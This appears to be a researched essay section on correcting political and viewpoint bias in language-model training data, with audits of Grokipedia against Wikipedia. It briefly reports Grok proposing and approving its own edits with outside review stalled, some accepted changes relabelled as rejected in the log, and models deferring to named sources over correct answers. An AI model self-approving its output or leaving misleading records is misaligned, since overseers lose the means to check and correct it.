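Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) tested a one-way pronoun swap in *Pythia*, a family of models with published training data and saved copies from throughout training. Starting from a late copy, they repeated the last 7% of pretraining with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The models were then less likely to match jobs with the stereotypical sex, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. This is strong evidence that the pronouns caused the change, because the researchers altered nothing else. The method also took far less compute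 than training from the beginning.

The bias changed sign in the largest model, which shows how easily such a correction can overshoot. A swap can also make a true sentence false, for example when the sentence is about a particular king. Models can learn these false statements, as Krestnikov found when he swapped names in Wikipedia paragraphs.

Political viewpoint is even harder to correct, because it has few neat pairs of words to swap. Swapping the party names in "The governing party voted against the flood wall" would produce a false claim about the opposition.

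### Neutralising sentences

In *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, Pryzant and colleagues (2020) trained models to remove the slant from a sentence while keeping its content. They used about 180,000 pairs of Wikipedia sentences, taken from before and after edits that cited the site's neutrality rule. A typical edit replaces "exposed as" with "described as". Where the editor had changed a single word, the best models reproduced the edited sentence exactly a little under half the time. This figure somewhat understates their success, because a sentence often has more than one acceptable neutral version.

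The larger problem is that much of the slant in news comes from which information a report includes and how it arranges it. *Conflicts in Texts*, a survey by Liu and Roth (2025), describes a collection of 300 news articles in which annotators marked 1,727 biased passages. This kind of bias was more common than bias in the choice of words. A program that edits one sentence at a time can change "starved" to "reduced", but it can't add a fact the report left out, such as the unrepaired flood wall.

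Developers now have language models rewrite whole pages, usually to make training more efficient rather than to make the text neutral. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues had a model paraphrase web pages in several styles, including Wikipedia's. Training on the paraphrases and the originals together was about three times as fast as training on the originals alone.

Such a paraphrase could turn the diary entry about the Harl flood, "Water on the stairs when I woke, and I have never been so frightened," into an encyclopedic sentence like "Floodwater entered homes overnight, causing distress." The new version is calm and probably true, but it leaves out the person who saw the water and was frightened. The words "homes" and "distress" also come from the rewriting model, which would tend to make similar changes to millions of other pages.

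In the book-review study by Majer and colleagues, no model covered much more than half of the readers' perspectives, which gives some idea of how much variety paraphrasing could remove. But those models were writing new reviews, and a paraphrase should stay closer to its source. Keeping the original texts alongside the paraphrases, as Maini and colleagues did, limits the loss of variety but also keeps the bias.

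### Grokipedia

Elon Musk has proposed rewriting training data on a much larger scale. In June 2025 he announced that Grok, his company xAI's model, would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and that xAI would then retrain Grok on the result. *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok to rewrite human knowledge* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Musk wanted to do this because he thinks models trained on uncorrected data contain too much "garbage".

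People who correct a model's bias may introduce their own. In February 2025, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge*, an xAI employee instructed Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI confirmed the change and called it unauthorised.

The closest public example of such a rewrite is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. xAI launched it that October with about 885,000 articles. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) compared nearly all of them with Wikipedia. (Triedman works part-time as a contractor for the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial arm.) The 56% that carried a notice saying Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia were close to the originals. The rest differed more, as did articles on politicians and controversial subjects.

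Grokipedia's sources were also worse by Wikipedia's standards. Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted some sites, and 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one of them, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because Grokipedia's articles are longer and cite twice as many sources. Blacklisted sites made up 0.1% of Grokipedia's citations and 0.04% of Wikipedia's. The comparison also assumes that Wikipedia's editors judge sources fairly, which Musk disputes, but Triedman and Mantzarlis found a similar gap using reliability scores from outside Wikipedia. Sources in the upper part of that scale made up 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's.

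*How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compares the two encyclopedias on 17,790 of the most-edited subjects. Grokipedia had 21 references per thousand words, and Wikipedia had 35. The Grokipedia articles that had diverged from Wikipedia cited news outlets that were further to the right on average, mainly in politics, history and religion. This comparison measures the outlets' reputations and does not assess what the articles say.

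Two later audits examined the text itself. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four language models rate articles about 1,394 government ministers from around the world, on a scale from strongly biased against the person to strongly biased in favour. Of the models' ratings, 39% indicated bias for Grokipedia and 30% for Wikipedia. All four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased. Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians from parties on the economic right and less favourable to those from parties that support LGBT equality, while Wikipedia was slightly more favourable to politicians from parties that support LGBT equality.

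The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Claude called only 15% of Grokipedia's articles neutral, whereas DeepSeek called 84% neutral, and Vlahos and colleagues didn't check any model's ratings against people's. Their instructions to the models used Wikipedia's definition of neutrality, which might have favoured Wikipedia, but when they removed the definition for a sample of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same.

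*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) uses a classifier that estimates the probability that a sentence's author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. An article's lean is the first probability minus the second, averaged over its sentences. In February 2026, Grokipedia's article leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republican politicians and 53% of Democrats. For example, Wikipedia reports that Ohio's governor signed an abortion law, while Grokipedia's sentence about the signing also calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate".

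Among politicians with a voting record in Congress, the change from Wikipedia to Grokipedia followed a straight line:

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

The score comes from votes and runs from roughly −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative.

| Ideology score | Predicted shift |
|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.069 to the left |
| −0.3 | almost none |
| 0 | 0.067 to the right |
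| 0.3 | 0.135 to the right |
| 0.6 | 0.203 to the right |

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum and doesn't favour a party. The stretching is clear, but the point where scores stay the same lies among the Democrats, and a politician who scores 0.6 moves right about three times as far as one who scores −0.6 moves left. Republicans whose races Musk's political fund had spent money on showed no clear extra shift, which is evidence against the simplest account of his influence as owner.

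One explanation they suggest is that the model writes about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. This would fit the account of a model as a mixture of authors, since the people who write most about a politician are often admirers. The viewpoint that a rewriting model adds would then change with the subject, so neither the model's developer nor a single left-right score would be enough to describe it. But the classifier can't distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's positions, so longer descriptions would also produce some stretching.

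Using one model to rewrite text also affects how errors get corrected. On Wikipedia, anyone can see an article's history and argue with its editors. Koch and Posztos cite earlier research that found less bias in Wikipedia articles with more revisions. Grokipedia let readers suggest changes, but by early 2026 Grok was mostly proposing and approving its own, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). In August, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) reported that no suggestion had received a decision since late April and that 13,002 were waiting. Some accepted changes had also been relabelled as rejected in the log.

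Other AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March, compared with about 25 million times for Wikipedia. One model's wording is therefore already reaching users of other models through search, whether or not anyone trains on it.

### Putting the source before the text

A developer can also leave the text alone and show the model where it came from. In *metadata conditioning*, each training document begins with a label, such as the address of its website. Two invented documents show why this could help a model learn a viewpoint as somebody's:

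- from an activists' site: "The town flooded because of cuts."
- from a water board's site: "The town flooded because of rain."

Without labels, the last word follows the same text in both documents. Raising the probability of "cuts" lowers the penalty on one document and raises it on the other. If the penalty is −log₂ of the probability the model assigned to the correct word, the total penalty is lowest when each word gets 50%. With labels, the text before the last word differs, so the model can give a high probability to "cuts" after one label and to "rain" after the other.

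| | Probability of the correct word | Penalty per document |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 50% | 1 bit |
| Label that the model ignores | 50% | 1 bit |
| Label that the model uses | 95% | 0.07 bits |

Training therefore rewards the model for connecting each explanation with its source. In *Negation Neglect*, training did not reward the model for using the warnings in this way, because the documents all made the same claim. Source labels should work best where sources disagree. If every site in the corpus blames cuts, a model can predict the explanation without using the labels.

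Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained models this way for 90% of pretraining. They calculated the penalty only on the document, so the model wasn't trained to predict the label. They left the labels out for the last 10% because a model trained with labels throughout did badly when tested without them. It scored 28.8% on one set of difficult science questions, compared with 42.7% for a model trained entirely without labels.

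With this final stage, a model of 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training on the same amount of text. Ordinary training needed 50% more text to match it. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, but they found gains at four model sizes and on three corpora. The method takes almost no extra work, since web corpora usually include the addresses.

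Adding the label to a prompt can also steer the model's output. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model's writing less toxic. Gao and colleagues also replaced the addresses with meaningless codes during training, and concluded that a label helps mainly by grouping documents from one source. The model learns what a source is like from its text, much as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model learned which random tag marked reliable text.

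None of those tests measures viewpoint. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) came closer in *MAPLE* by testing facts that depend on where the reader lives. They trained models on English-language news, with or without the web address, country and continent before each article. They then asked each question, such as which agency publishes the census, for two countries and counted how often the model's preferred answer changed to match the country.

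| Parameters | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Every model in the table was given the country in the prompt, so the difference comes from training, but it is small. Tripling the model's size helped much more than adding labels, and even the best model switched correctly on only about a quarter of the pairs. A model that can't reliably connect a census agency with its country probably won't do much better at connecting an opinion with its party.

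*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that labeling pages with their web addresses sped up training, but labeling them by topic, format or quality didn't. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed quality scores also helped, though coarse ones didn't, and that combining two useful labels gave no further benefit. Both papers measured general ability. If viewpoint works the same way, marking pages "left" or "right" would help less than naming the site.

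Another option is to add dates to the training of language models, which *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) credits Dhingra and colleagues with doing in 2022. *TiMoE* (2025) trains a separate small model on each period's text. For a question about a given year, it combines only the models whose text is no later than that year. This reduced answers that were wrong for their date by about 15%, but scores on general tests fell slightly. TiMoE dates a page by when it was collected rather than when it was written, so an 1890 sermon collected from the web in 2015 would count as a text from 2015.

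Labeling text by its web address has a similar weakness. Waight and colleagues found Chinese state wording on the sites of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer. Labels based on web addresses would have listed the companies as the source instead of the state.

Labelling can also make a model worse at inferring who wrote a text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this with artificial languages with known hidden rules. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring a text's hidden features from a short prompt, and caught up only when the prompt was longer. When a label identifies the author, the model has less need to learn to infer the author from the text. This is a serious drawback for chatbots, because most questions people ask them are short and unlabelled.

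Some models already trust named sources too much. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that seven of the eight models tested reversed 45% to 88% of their correct answers when told that a verified source endorsed a wrong answer. Gao and colleagues also improved their model's scores with a label naming a trivia site that doesn't exist, so a false label can work as well as a real one.

### Keeping each annotator's answer

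Classifiers and post-training both rely on people's judgments of text, and developers have usually combined those judgments into one answer. Suppose ten residents read "The council starved our flood defences", and six call it fair comment while four call it unfair. A dataset can store the result in several ways:

- "fair", by majority vote;
- 60% fair and 40% unfair;
- ten separate answers, each with a code for the person who gave it.

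If six of ten annotators choose one label and four disagree, training on the majority label pushes the model towards certainty, as if the four had made a mistake. Training on the share of annotators who chose each label pushes it towards 60% instead, but the model can't learn who disagrees or why. Only training on each annotator's answer lets it predict that a particular kind of reader will object.

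Labels depend on who the annotators are. Liu and Roth describe research in which conservative annotators were less likely to flag slurs against Black people and more likely to call African American English offensive. Models trained on a single label per text also do badly on texts that people disagree about, often treating them as mislabelled.

Creangă and Dinu (2024), in *Designing NLP Systems That Adapt to Diverse Worldviews*, argue for recording annotators' values and reasons as well. For example, whether "It is dark outside" implies that going out is dangerous depends on where and who you are. They tested the idea on 290 social media posts that a liberal man and a moderately conservative woman had both rated for offensiveness. A model trained on their combined labels had an F1 score of 0.30. Training a separate model for each person raised the score to 0.36, and adding their backgrounds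 raised it to 0.38. With only two people and 290 posts, the last increase could easily be due to chance.

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study with less encouraging results. It compared 15 methods for predicting individual annotators' answers on 46 datasets. The methods were less accurate for people who disagreed more with other annotators. For each additional standard deviation of disagreement, the squared error rose by 0.025 times the square of the scale's range, or 250 squared points on a scale from 0 to 100. The number of answers a person had supplied made no significant difference.

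Storing minority opinions is therefore not enough for a model to learn them. Part of the result may be noise, because a careless annotator also often disagrees with the others and is hard to predict. To address this, Creangă and Dinu would ask annotators to justify their answers and then review them, which multiplies the cost of each label. Keeping a file that links named or coded people to their politics also creates a privacy risk. Creangă and Dinu accept that keeping every answer doesn't make every answer equally valid, which matters most when the subject is hate speech.

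Some systems show readers where sources disagree. Liu and Roth describe a search method that groups documents by viewpoint, which users preferred to a list ranked by relevance, and a summariser that selects reviews to produce pros, cons and a verdict. They also report that, on controversial questions, models chose evidence mostly by how closely a document matched the question and often disregarded whether it cited any science. A model can therefore present several positions and still support each with documents that are relevant but poorly sourced.

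### What post-training can repair

Developers mostly correct political slant after pretraining, without changing the corpus. Their own tests suggest that this works well for the most visible faults. In November 2025 Anthropic published an evaluation with 1,350 pairs of requests, such as essays defending a left-wing position and its right-wing counterpart. A model counted as even-handed on a pair if it gave both requests similar help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less political bias than their predecessors on about 500 questions, and that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias.

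Both companies used their own models as judges and wrote their own definitions of bias. The choice of definition matters a great deal, because a model can write equally good essays for both sides without mentioning the other side in either one. On another of Anthropic's measures, Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 28% of its answers.

Training a model to be even-handed between American parties doesn't make it even-handed about everything else in its corpus. Messing found that newer models still praise China's government more in Chinese than in English, after years of this kind of training. Post-training also can't supply facts that no writer recorded, and it may fix one weakness but leave a related one. *Authority Bias in Language Models* reports that post-training has made models less inclined to agree with whatever a user asserts, but that they still defer to a named source.

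### What correction should aim for

Suppose a rumour spreads after the Harl flood that the water company opened a sluice gate on purpose. The gate's log shows that it stayed shut all night, but 40% of the town believes the rumour. People who all want an unbiased corpus could disagree about how it should represent this rumour.

| Aim | What the corpus should contain |
|---|---|
| Balance | As much text for the rumour as against it |
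| Accuracy | Text which states that the gate stayed shut |
| Representation | The rumour in about 40% of the text, as in the town |
| Transparency | Both accounts, with a record of who gave each and on what evidence |

Of the ways to correct viewpoint bias, giving every viewpoint equal weight conflicts most plainly with truth. A model learns frequencies, so if half the documents blame a company, the model will blame it about half the time, whether or not it was at fault. Krestnikov's models did almost exactly this when a consistent false rule appeared in the training data as often as the correct one. Equal weighting also gives a share of the weight to any new position someone invents.

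Wikipedia's rule avoids this by giving views space in proportion to their support in reliable sources. For their audit, Vlahos and colleagues used a similar definition that requires fair and proportional coverage and forbids exaggerating fringe views. However, a proportional corpus omits anything missing from its sources, even if it is true.

Accuracy seems the natural standard, and it works for the sluice gate. But Musk also justified his plan as a way of deleting errors, so aiming for accuracy doesn't settle who decides what counts as an error. Accuracy is also no guide to whether a town should have paid for flood walls or a new town hall. Representation suits that question better because the aim is to reflect what people want. For the gate, though, representing what people believe would put a popular mistake into the training data.

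Murray-Rust and colleagues favour a form of transparency in which developers state a model's position and open it to challenge. They distinguish between the position the developers hold, the one they intend the model to have and the one it shows in use. Grokipedia shows why the last two need to be distinguished. xAI presents it as less biased than Wikipedia, but Grok's own ratings contradict that claim.

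A published position still needs independent measurement, and it helps only readers who look it up. The developer must also still decide what to put in the corpus. For most text, the sensible aim depends on the kind of claim. Factual claims, such as those about the gate, call for accuracy, while disputed judgments, such as those at the town hall, call for fair coverage of the disagreement. But many sentences contain both. "Cuts caused the flood" is partly about the flood's physical causes, which someone can check, and partly about how much protection the council owed the town.
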